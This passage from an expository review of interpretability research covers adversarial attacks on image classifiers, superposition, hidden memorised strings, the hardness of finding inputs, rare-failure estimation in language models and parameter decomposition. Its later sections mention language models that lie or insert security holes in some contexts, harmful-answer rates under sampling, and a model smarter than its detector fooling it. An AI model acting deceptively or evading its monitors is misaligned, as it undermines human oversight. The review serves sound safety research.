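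Many of the pictures look like parts of digits. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns pick out the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two pick out the bottom. The negative patterns are harder to read but tend to match features a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a few patterns matter much, since Pearce and colleagues kept a handful per digit and lost about 0.01% in accuracy.

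With all the patterns included, the formula gives exactly the network's scores on every possible image, so the worst-case disagreement $W$ is zero. No circuit in GPT-2 has a $W$ close to zero. The explanation implies every mistake the network will make, though someone still has to work out what those mistakes are.

Patterns for different digits overlap, so adding a pattern for 3 to an image to make the network classify it as a 3 would raise other scores too. To avoid this, Pearce and colleagues took the ten leading positive patterns and calculated a mask $m_i$ for each, with $v_i \cdot m_i = 1$ and $v_j \cdot m_i = 0$ for the other nine. Adding $c$ times the mask to an image changes the term $\lambda_i(v_i \cdot x)^2$ to $\lambda_i(v_i \cdot x + c)^2$ and leaves the other nine terms unchanged. If $v_i \cdot x$ was 0.1 and $c$ is 0.4, the term becomes 25 times as large.

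They computed these masks without running the network. Masks made from the three leading patterns for the digit 3 reduced average accuracy much more than control masks with the same pixels randomly shuffled, and they changed more of the answers to 3. Shuffling keeps the same pixel values, so the amount of change cannot explain the difference. The paper plots these effects but doesn't state their size in the text. It also doesn't compare the masks with standard attacks, which search for a damaging change without using any explanation of the network, so it is unclear whether the explanation makes an attacker more effective.

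The attack worked on networks trained with and without random noise added to the images. Training with noise usually makes a classifier less sensitive to stray pixels. For the networks trained without it, Pearce and colleagues restricted the mask to pixels around the edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1% of examples.

The networks trained without noise are a clear success for the adversarial standard. Their patterns put weight on isolated pixels near the edge, where digits rarely reach, so a person looking at the pictures could predict that lighting those pixels would change the answer. In the noise-trained networks, the patterns looked like sensible pen strokes, and the mask for 3 did not look like a 3. Finding this attack required calculating how the patterns overlap, because looking at the pictures would not have revealed it.

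The patterns can also explain a natural error. One network classified a handwritten 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the leading pattern for 7 better than the patterns for 2, which respond to more curved strokes. This is a single example, explained afterwards, but someone who had studied the patterns could have predicted that the network would have trouble with 2s drawn this way.

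### How tiny changes add up

Researchers usually explain a feature in a larger classifier by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. If these all contain wheels, they call it a wheel detector. These labels can be correct for every feature without helping to predict an attack, because they describe strong responses and an attack can consist of thousands of weak ones.

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a wheel detector adds these up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each number by 0.01. A single change moves the total by 0.0001. If the attacker chooses every change to push the same way, the total moves by

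$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.31,$$

whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.0055. The attack is roughly 55 times as effective as random noise, so a detector can be reliable on noisy photographs and still be easy to fool.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that something similar happens among a network's internal features. Superposition is the storage of more features than a network has neurons, at the price of small interference between them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and when there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $f_i$ is its direction, with length 1, then a later layer that tries to read feature $j$ gets

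$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few of them, so the interference stays small, and the network can learn a threshold that removes it. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the wheel feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05, each contributes only 0.005, but the total is 0.5. None of the 100 features needs to be related to wheels. The false signal then passes to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

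Gorton and Lewis suggest thinking of ordinary training as keeping average interference low, and of adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to fool it, as more like keeping worst-case interference low. The same distinction between average and worst case applies to a circuit's score.

### Testing the superposition account

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appears, because a network packs in more features when they are rare. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally meant more damage from an attack of a fixed relative size. However, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that the arrangement matters as well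 as the amount.

They also tested the reverse effect by using adversarial training to make the toy networks more robust. This reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

Both results are causal evidence, since the researchers changed one thing and observed the other. The first isolates the cause less well, because making features rarer also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis reply that this change in inputs should make the networks with more superposition look safer, not more vulnerable.

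Their evidence from a real classifier is weaker. They used versions of ResNet18, a widely used image network, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a small number of active features. Sparse autoencoders should do worse when there is more superposition, and they did better on the more robust versions.

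This shows that adversarial training lowers the autoencoder's error. Gorton and Lewis could not think of an explanation other than reduced superposition, but that explanation is still an inference. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether robustness changed too, so their experiments did not test the claim that superposition makes real classifiers vulnerable.

They also found that attacked images activate more features, though this evidence is only correlational. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

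Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted attacks from the way features overlap. Their toy networks had to pass evidence about many classes through a narrow layer. The researchers calculated the most damaging change from the weights and compared it with the changes found by a standard attack search. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. When they widened the layer to one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

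Stevinson and colleagues also inserted narrow layers into vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention layers like GPT-2's. Using only the weights of the final layer, they predicted which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower while changing the classification from, say, truck to car. On a dataset with ten classes, their predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with the ten-dimensional layer, so interference between classes apparently explains little of their structure in that case. The network with the two-dimensional layer was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on ordinary images compared with 89.3% for the wider one. They conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

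### Fragile patterns that really do predict the answer

The main rival account is that attacks exploit real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the right label. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns. They are fragile, so an attacker can fool the classifier with a tiny change that makes such a pattern point to the wrong class.

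Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of a pattern in image $x$. The pattern is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. The patterns in question are useful but not robust.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is an experiment with mislabelled images. The researchers altered a picture of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until a classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this throughout a training set of small photographs in ten classes and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, they altered and relabelled every image in a class as the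 same wrong class, so that all dogs became "cats", for example, and the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something true about cats from alterations that nobody could see.

The two accounts lead to different judgements of a list of features that fails to predict attacks. If the cause is interference, the list may still be correct for ordinary images, where interference hardly matters, and its failure to predict attacks is a limit on its scope. If the cause is fragile patterns, the network uses them on ordinary images too, so a list that mentions only ears and tails is faulty even within its scope, because it leaves out part of how the network gets its right answers. Ilyas and colleagues draw this conclusion too, writing that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long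 as models rely on such patterns.

Later evidence suggests that fragile patterns account for many but not all attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also attacked one network and tested the altered images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If an attack barely affects the other networks, it probably exploits a quirk of the first one rather than a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

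With changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64.3% of successful attacks moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes. At 8/255, a common size in this research, only 0.2% did. The researchers also deliberately made attacks that would not carry over to other networks. Small random crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the original answer about 86% of the time, and training on the attacked images with their false labels gave accuracy close to guessing.

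However, the test cannot fully separate the rival accounts, because attacks based on interference can also carry over between networks. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, between 5% and 98% of attacks carried over, depending on how strongly correlations in the data constrained different networks to the same arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis also propose that the mislabelling result occurs because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this.

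*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the rival account more directly. It argues that if fragile patterns were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Researchers have also tried to remove the fragile patterns from training images, but networks trained normally on the cleaned images resist attack far less than adversarially trained networks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0% with normal training on the cleaned images and 61.6% with adversarial training. The 2023 paper took this gap as a sign that robust patterns are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues found instead that networks trained on the cleaned images go back to using fragile patterns, which supports the original account but makes its remedy look harder to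 apply.

### A guarantee of stability

One might require more of an explanation than a good average score without requiring it to predict attacks. *Certified Circuits* offers one such standard, a stability guarantee. For each class, such as "African crocodile", the researchers started with 50 photographs. They deleted each one with probability 0.6, ran an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a component only if they could be confident that the method would select it in more than 95% of such runs. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one photograph would then leave the selection unchanged.

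The guarantee doesn't cover changes to a photograph the finished circuit classifies, so an attacker could alter every pixel without violating it. The paper contrasts this with work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to its input. Their method comes much closer to the adversarial standard, but it needs exact verification, which has restricted it to small networks and simple datasets.

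The certified circuits did very well on unfamiliar images. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet18. The circuits contain about a quarter to two-fifths of ResNet-101's components.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
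| Natural photographs selected to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. They also report 98% on another set of images whose objects belong to none of the network's classes, so that score can hardly mean that the circuits recognised the objects. The scores on standard photographs come from the same images the researchers used to find the circuits. In a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by only about two percentage points.

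The last row of the table also shows that the circuits don't explain the network's failures. The full network gets 7% of those photographs right and the certified circuits get 94%, so on at least 87% of them a circuit is right where the network is wrong. As with GPT-2's errors on names, the circuit leaves out whatever makes the model fail. This helps to locate the problem, because removing the other components removes the error. Some of the excluded components responded to things that often appear alongside the object, such as wrists in pictures of digital watches. But the certificate does not indicate that the full network will fail.

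### What a list of features would need

To predict these attacks, an explanation would have to say how features overlap and how much interference the network can tolerate, as well as what each feature detects. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues this is enough for an exact prediction. Let $E$ be the weights leading into the narrow layer, and let $u_j$ and $u_k$ be the weights that read out the right class and a wrong one. An attacker who may make a change of total length $\varepsilon$ can shift the scores in favour of the wrong class by at most

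$$\varepsilon\,\lVert E^{\top}(u_k-u_j)\rVert.$$

The network can be fooled whenever the correct class leads by less than this amount. If the lead is 2 and the length on the right-hand side is 10, a change just over 0.2 is enough. The formula can be used to find which images are vulnerable and how to alter them, without a search.

A deep classifier has no such simple formula, because the effect of a change depends on which units are active in every layer it passes through. Pearce and colleagues hope bilinear layers would make it possible to prove limits on a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out, but they have not done this. Even a complete account of overlaps would predict only the attacks that exploit them. To predict other attacks, an explanation would also have to list fragile patterns, including ones that no person can name. Predicting adversarial bugs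 would require analysing the particular network, since another network trained the same way may not share them.

Current tools for listing features tend to discard the information needed to predict rare failures. One type of sparse autoencoder that Gorton and Lewis used keeps only the 8, 16 or 32 most active features at a time and sets the rest to zero. This makes the list short enough to read, but an attack that slightly raises a hundred features might barely show up in it.

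## Small networks that hide memorised strings

Pearce and colleagues could calculate damaging masks because their formula let them work backwards from an output to an input. For some networks, working backwards may take impossibly long, no matter how well a person understands the network. Requiring an explanation to produce a failing input would then partly test computing power.

An experiment from June 2026 studied a small version of this problem. The experimenters trained small networks to recognise 16 secret strings of zeros and ones, then tried to recover the strings. The strings resemble the trigger of a Trojan because they are rare inputs that produce an unusual output. They are not failures, though, since the network is right to accept them.

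### Searching for the strings

Each network reads a string and gives it a score, which should be high for the 16 secrets and low for everything else. The experimenters used networks with one, two or three hidden layers and trained them in two ways. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In near-miss training, half were random strings and half were secrets with each bit flipped with a fixed probability.

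The strings in these tests were apparently 28 bits long, since the experimenters compare their computing budget with the computation needed to run a network on all $2^{28}$ inputs. They tried all of these roughly 268 million strings to check what the networks had learned. After near-miss training, no other string scored as high as any secret, except in the single-layer bilinear networks. After balanced training, at most about five other strings did.

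The most successful searches used hill climbing, which flips one bit at a time and keeps the flip if the score rises. One version also tries flipping two bits when it gets stuck, and another starts from strings read off the weights of individual neurons. Searches that used the network's gradients, like many attacks on language models, did worse. Each method had about 2% of the computing needed to try every string, so random guessing with the same amount of computing would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average.

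The table shows the average number of secrets the best method found. Each of the four rows uses a different nonlinear function. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU² also squares the result, and SwiGLU is a variant of the bilinear layer that Pearce and colleagues used.

| Function | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 layers | Balanced, 3 layers | Near-miss, 1 layer | Near-miss, 2 layers | Near-miss, 3 layers |
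|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| ReLU² | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After balanced training, the searches found at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets at every depth. After near-miss training, they found between 0.25 and 2 in three-layer networks, and only the ReLU result is clearly better than guessing.

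Hill climbing works when a partly correct string scores higher than a completely wrong one. Random strings rarely resemble a secret, so balanced training does little to make a network score nearly correct strings as low as random ones. Near-miss training strongly encourages this. If only a complete match raised the score, a search would have to try about 17 million strings for each secret it found. But the two kinds of training also differ in how often they include an exact secret, so the near-misses may not explain the whole effect.

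### Reading the strings from the weights

The experimenters also trained a second network, a weight-reader, to predict a small network's secrets from its weights. They trained it on thousands of small networks whose secrets they knew, then tested it on new ones. These networks had longer strings than those in the first tests, so the results are not directly comparable. The table again gives the number of secrets found out of 16, for the weight-reader and two simpler methods.

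| Networks | Signs of neurons' weights | Hill climbing from those signs | Weight-reader, 16 guesses | Weight-reader, 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, 1 layer | 2.17 | 15.74 | 7.17 | 10.47 |
| 34 bits, 3 layers | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 64 bits, 3 layers | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 3.28 |

The weight-reader's lead over the other methods was largest on the 64-bit networks, though with 16 guesses it barely beat reading the signs of the weights. It found only 1.82 of the 16 secrets, but that is far more than luck would produce, because a random 64-bit string has about one chance in $10^{18}$ of being a secret. The weights evidently contain some information about the strings that a trained reader can use. The amount varies widely between secrets. In a typical network, the reader gave the easiest secret a probability of around 1 in 5,000 and the hardest a probability not much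 better than chance.

The 34-bit secrets were almost impossible to find, so longer strings were not harder to recover here. The 64-bit networks had twice as many neurons per layer, and their training gave extra weight to the secrets. Either difference might explain the result.

### Why finding an input can be hard

A search may fail only because it was done badly, but a logic puzzle called 3-SAT gives computer scientists a stronger reason to expect such searches to be hard. The puzzle has a list of variables, each either true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Solving it means finding out whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but with 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such puzzle.

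3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is also NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

*Reluplex* (2017) includes a recipe for turning any 3-SAT puzzle into a neural network, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof. The recipe uses small pieces of network that do logic. If the inputs are 0 or 1, then

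$$\text{not}(x) = 1 - x, \qquad \text{or}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

The second formula gives $1 - 1 = 0$ when all three inputs are 0, and $1 - 0 = 1$ when at least one is 1. A separate "or" piece checks each clause, and the last layer adds up the results. For a puzzle with 50 clauses, the network outputs 50 exactly when every clause is true. Another piece checks that each input is 0 or 1, since two inputs of 0.5 could otherwise together satisfy a clause.

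A fast general method for finding an input that makes a network output a chosen number could also solve every 3-SAT problem, so finding such inputs is NP-hard.

Restricting the shape of the network hardly makes the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for deep networks only four neurons wide that take a single number as input, by encoding all the true-or-false values in the digits of that number. The problem becomes easy when the network is one neuron wide or the number of nonlinear units has a fixed limit.

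### What hardness does not show

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. But the proofs use networks deliberately constructed from logic puzzles. Sälzer and Lange describe those in the basic proof as "a very specific class". Ordinary training might never produce anything like them, and the balanced networks in the June experiment were easy to search.

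The results also concern how the work grows as networks get larger, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to search. For example, trying every string on the 28-bit networks recovers all 16 secrets with about 50 times as much work as the failed searches. A proof about networks in general also does not cover someone who has extra information, such as the training data.

The experimenters had hoped that naturally trained networks would be easier to search than the worst case. Their results count against this, since near-miss training isn't designed to hide anything. But they tried only a few methods, and somebody may find a better one.

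Computational hardness gives a clear counterexample to the strictest form of the adversarial standard. Someone who builds a network from a 3-SAT puzzle knows what every weight is for, but may still be unable to find an input that produces the highest score. Similarly, suppose a program checks passwords by scrambling them with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. An engineer who reads the program can tell that it accepts exactly the inputs whose scrambled form matches the stored one, but can't produce such an input. Even the exact formula of Pearce and colleagues doesn't remove this difficulty, because choosing black-or-white pixels to maximise a sum of that kind is NP-hard in general.

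### Finding bad contexts in language models

*Eliciting bad contexts* poses a version of the problem for language models that matters for safety. A model behaves well in one context but would misbehave in a related one, for example by lying or inserting a security hole into code. The task is to find the second context, given the first. Looking inside the model would presumably help with the search, and a person could confirm a success just by running the model and reading its output.

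The researchers who posed the problem reported that no approach had worked yet. They acknowledged that it might be harder for a model to construct a whole bad context than to detect that one exists, as the hardness results would suggest. But they expected this to be a small part of the problem in practice, and thought that solving only the easier cases would remove a lot of risk.

A commenter also objected that, with enough optimisation, an attacker can make almost any language model write almost anything. According to the commenter, an attacker who controls the numbers that represent a single input word can dictate about 124 words or word-pieces of output half the time. If any bad output counts as a failure, every model fails, and we learn nothing about how a particular model tends to behave from knowing that a bad context exists.

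The researchers agreed that this was a problem. They thought such attacks could still be sensibly distinguished from contexts in which a model misbehaves of its own accord, though they had no full definition of the distinction. *ContextBench*, a set of tests for methods that search for contexts, partly addresses the problem by measuring how fluent the altered text is as well as how strongly it produces the target behaviour. This penalises gibberish, but a fluent text can still be an attack.

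### Estimating how often a failure occurs

A weaker demand is to estimate how probable a rare output is without finding an input that causes it. This is harder than saying that failures exist, but easier than producing one. Wu and Hilton set out the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Let $D$ be a distribution of inputs, $M$ the model, and $C$ a test that gives 1 for the outputs of interest and 0 for the rest. The quantity to estimate is

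$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big].$$

If the probability is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of random samples, sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) compared methods of estimating how often a language model ranks a given word first. It used models with one, two and four layers, and words that the models ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. For the rarest words, methods that search for such an input often found none and returned zero, while methods that use the model's internal activity still gave estimates.

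One of these methods starts with typical internal states and keeps those closest to producing the target word. It then makes variations of the states it kept and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If it keeps a tenth of the states in each of eight rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. The method never has to find a text that would cause the final states, and perhaps no such text exists. Its estimates depend on a simplified model of which internal states are likely, and some were far too low where that model fitted badly. Another method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words.

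Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, went further and estimated a network's average output without running any inputs. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to use such estimates to detect models that would misbehave only in rare circumstances. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution, including its averages and correlations, and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it. With as much computing as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computing does worse than guessing zero.

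The networks in that study were untrained and had random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that, for trained networks, the method would need information about the training process to track the structure that training puts into the weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which the step to trained networks remains to be done and is likely to be much harder.

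Other recent work fixes the prompt and asks how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad answer. The usual technique is importance sampling. Researchers alter the model so that bad answers become common, then correct for the alteration. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is its probability under the altered model, then

$$\Pr(\text{bad answer}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,C(y)\right].$$

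An answer that the alteration makes a million times more likely counts as a millionth of a case.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. But when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

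*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. Its method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the simplest events in the rarest range. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, errors for events rarer than one in ten million were mostly within a factor of about 16.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often prompts lead to excessively long answers. Their method needed no access to a model's internals, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated the prompts artificially, and they warn that the figures are not estimates of how often this happens in actual use.

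These last three methods find examples of the behaviour, so they add to the search for failures more than they replace it. Yang and colleagues point out that a failing input does not show how often the failure occurs. Every kind of estimate also needs a reliable test $C$ for what counts as a failure, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that a model smarter than its detector could fool it.

### Whether the test was unfair

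The June experimenters knew something true about their networks, that each one accepts 16 memorised strings and rejects everything else. On random 28-bit strings, a person who predicts rejection every time will agree with the network about 99.999994% of the time. The same person can calculate the probability that the network accepts a random string,

$$\frac{16}{2^{28}} \approx 0.00000006,$$

without finding an example.

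But this is knowledge of how the experimenters trained the networks, and it would be equally true of a network that recognised the strings in a completely different way. It meets the weaker demand without any understanding of the mechanism. An estimate is evidence of such understanding only if it is derived from the network itself. ARC's researchers conjecture that reasoning from a network's mechanism can always match random sampling, and Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents this as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But the conjecture allows access to the training process, so a test based on it would have to rule out answers obtained by reading the secrets from the training data.

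The failure to extract the strings probably shows a lack of understanding. The engineer with the password program can explain that the one-way function makes the search hard, but nobody has identified a similar obstacle in the three-layer networks. In the single-layer networks, the signs of the neurons' weights sometimes spell out a secret, so knowing how a network recognises a string can lead directly to the string. The weight-reader's partial success suggests that some of the secrets in the deeper networks can be recovered too.

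The experimenters designed the weight-reader so that they could work out how it extracts strings and turn this into a method that people could follow. It produces some of the right inputs, but nobody can explain how, so the experimenters have no such method.

The remaining secrets may still be unrecoverable. Training might have produced something close to a one-way function, in which case even a complete explanation of the network would not yield the strings. A fairer test would not require searching for them. The experimenters suggest giving someone both the weights and the secrets, and asking which other strings the network will score highly by mistake. One could also ask someone to make the network forget one string while it still recognises the other 15. Both tasks require knowing how the network uses its weights, and nobody could blame failure on the difficulty of guessing a string.

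## Splitting a language model's weights into parts

In the cases so far, people explained a network first and then looked for places where the explanation fails. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the search for failures part of constructing the explanation. They split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts, and while they trained the split, a search procedure repeatedly looked for ways to make it fail. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

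The method is partly a response to a problem with circuits made of whole attention heads, like the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. A head can do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads, so heads may be the wrong units for an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues let the training process find the units instead. In their model, for example, one pair of parts makes words attend to the words just before them in several heads at once.

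### Parts, importances and removals

At each step of its calculation, a network multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a table of weights, or matrix. The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where $u_c$ and $v_c$ are lists of numbers. Part $c$ adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the output, so $v_c$ determines what the part responds to and $u_c$ determines what it adds. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum and the original weights.

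A matrix has infinitely many splits of this kind, and most are uninformative. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the model needs only a few parts for any given input. They train a second network to estimate, from the model's internal activity, how important each part is at each word position. An importance $g_c$ of 1 means the part must be kept, while 0 means that removing some or all of it would not change the model's output. Training penalises high importances, so it favours splits in which most parts are removable most of the time.

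The researchers check these estimates by ablation. Each part gets a mask $m_c$, which is the fraction of the part that remains:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is 1 for any $r_c$, and the part keeps its full strength. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask equals $r_c$ and can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 0.4 can lose at most 60% of its strength. The masked matrix is $W'(r) = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^{\top}$, and the model should give nearly the same output with $W'(r)$ as with $W$ for every choice of $r$.

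This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removes them together would count both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, so the stricter test counts both as important.

Nobody can try every combination, so the method searches for a bad one. Write $f(x\,|\,W)$ for the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words in a text $x$. Over $B$ texts, the adversarial loss is

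$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_b\,|\,W)\,\big\|\,f(x_b\,|\,W'(r))\big).$$

The search calculates which small changes to the values $r_c$ would increase the divergence, makes them, and repeats. Training then adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce the divergence.

Two methods from 2025 already aimed for splits in which any combination of unneeded parts can be removed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the older one, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, as impractical because it takes too much compute and is sensitive to its settings. The paper's replacement method chose the values $r_c$ at random. It worked on toy models, but random choices rarely find the worst combination, and language models turned out to need a harder test. The 2026 method keeps the random removals and adds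 the adversary.

It also adds a penalty on parts that the model needs often, because a single part can otherwise do two unrelated jobs. If the model needs a part at $n$ positions, the penalty is roughly $n \log_2(1+n)$. One part needed at 1,000 positions adds about 9,967, while two parts needed at 500 positions each add about 8,969 together, so training can lower the penalty by separating the two jobs.

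### An adversary that chooses ablations

In adversarial parameter decomposition, the adversary chooses only which parts of the model to remove. The inputs are ordinary texts, whereas someone attacking an image classifier chooses the input.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a separate guarantee for each of these two kinds of challenge. One is the guarantee against small changes to the input. The other, patching robustness, requires a circuit to stay close to the full model on a fixed list of inputs, even when everything outside the circuit is set to any values that inputs from some region could produce. The region might be all small changes to a photograph, for example. The adversarial loss resembles the patching guarantee, but a search that finds no damaging ablation does not prove that none exists.

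A split could pass the removal test perfectly while the people using it had no idea which inputs make the model fail. But the test compares the masked model with the full model, not with the right answer, so if the full model completes a text wrongly, the important parts have to reproduce the mistake. The name circuit in GPT-2 did badly at reproducing the full model's mistakes.

An adversary can therefore check whether an explanation leaves anything out without anyone having to use the explanation to attack the model. Someone who rejects the adversarial standard as too strict could consistently accept adversarial ablation. They could ask for a complete account of what the model does on ordinary inputs without requiring it to cover strange ones.

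### The lookup table

The main argument for a strict removal test uses an imaginary split that reproduces the model perfectly but explains nothing. The split has one part $\theta_x$ for each training example $x$, which is a set of weights that happens to give the model's output on $x$. This part has an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other example. One filler part, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the parts add up to the model's real weights.

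Every example now needs only one part, which gives exactly the right output, but the split is just a lookup table. Its maker needed to know the model's outputs but not how the model produces them, and the table is useless on a new input.

The table's average and worst-case disagreement with the model are both zero on the training examples, so searching those examples more thoroughly would find none.

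Removing parts does expose the table. For example, a model might multiply its input by 3 and have 1,000 training examples. The table then has 1,000 parts with a weight of 3 each, plus a filler with a weight of $3 - 3{,}000 = -2{,}997$. On the first example, the first part alone gives the right answer. But the other 999 parts have an importance of 0 on that example, so the adversary may keep any of them. Keeping one of them as well makes the model multiply by 6. Keeping all of them and removing the filler makes it multiply by 3,000.

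Random removals would also expose this table, so the example supports testing many combinations more than using an adversary. It shows that reproducing outputs is not enough, even on every available example.

If a split passes the removal test, people can also combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the parts the model needs for one text and $S_2$ the parts it needs for another. The test permits keeping both sets for either text, so together they should reproduce both outputs. With the lookup table, combining the parts for two examples spoils both answers. Researchers could start with single sentences, work up to a whole ability such as choosing pronouns, and perhaps eventually cover the entire model.

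### Six parts or 150

The adversary matters more in an example from the real model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a small set of parts that preserves this prediction when all the others are removed, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also produce "her" when the sentence is about a lady.

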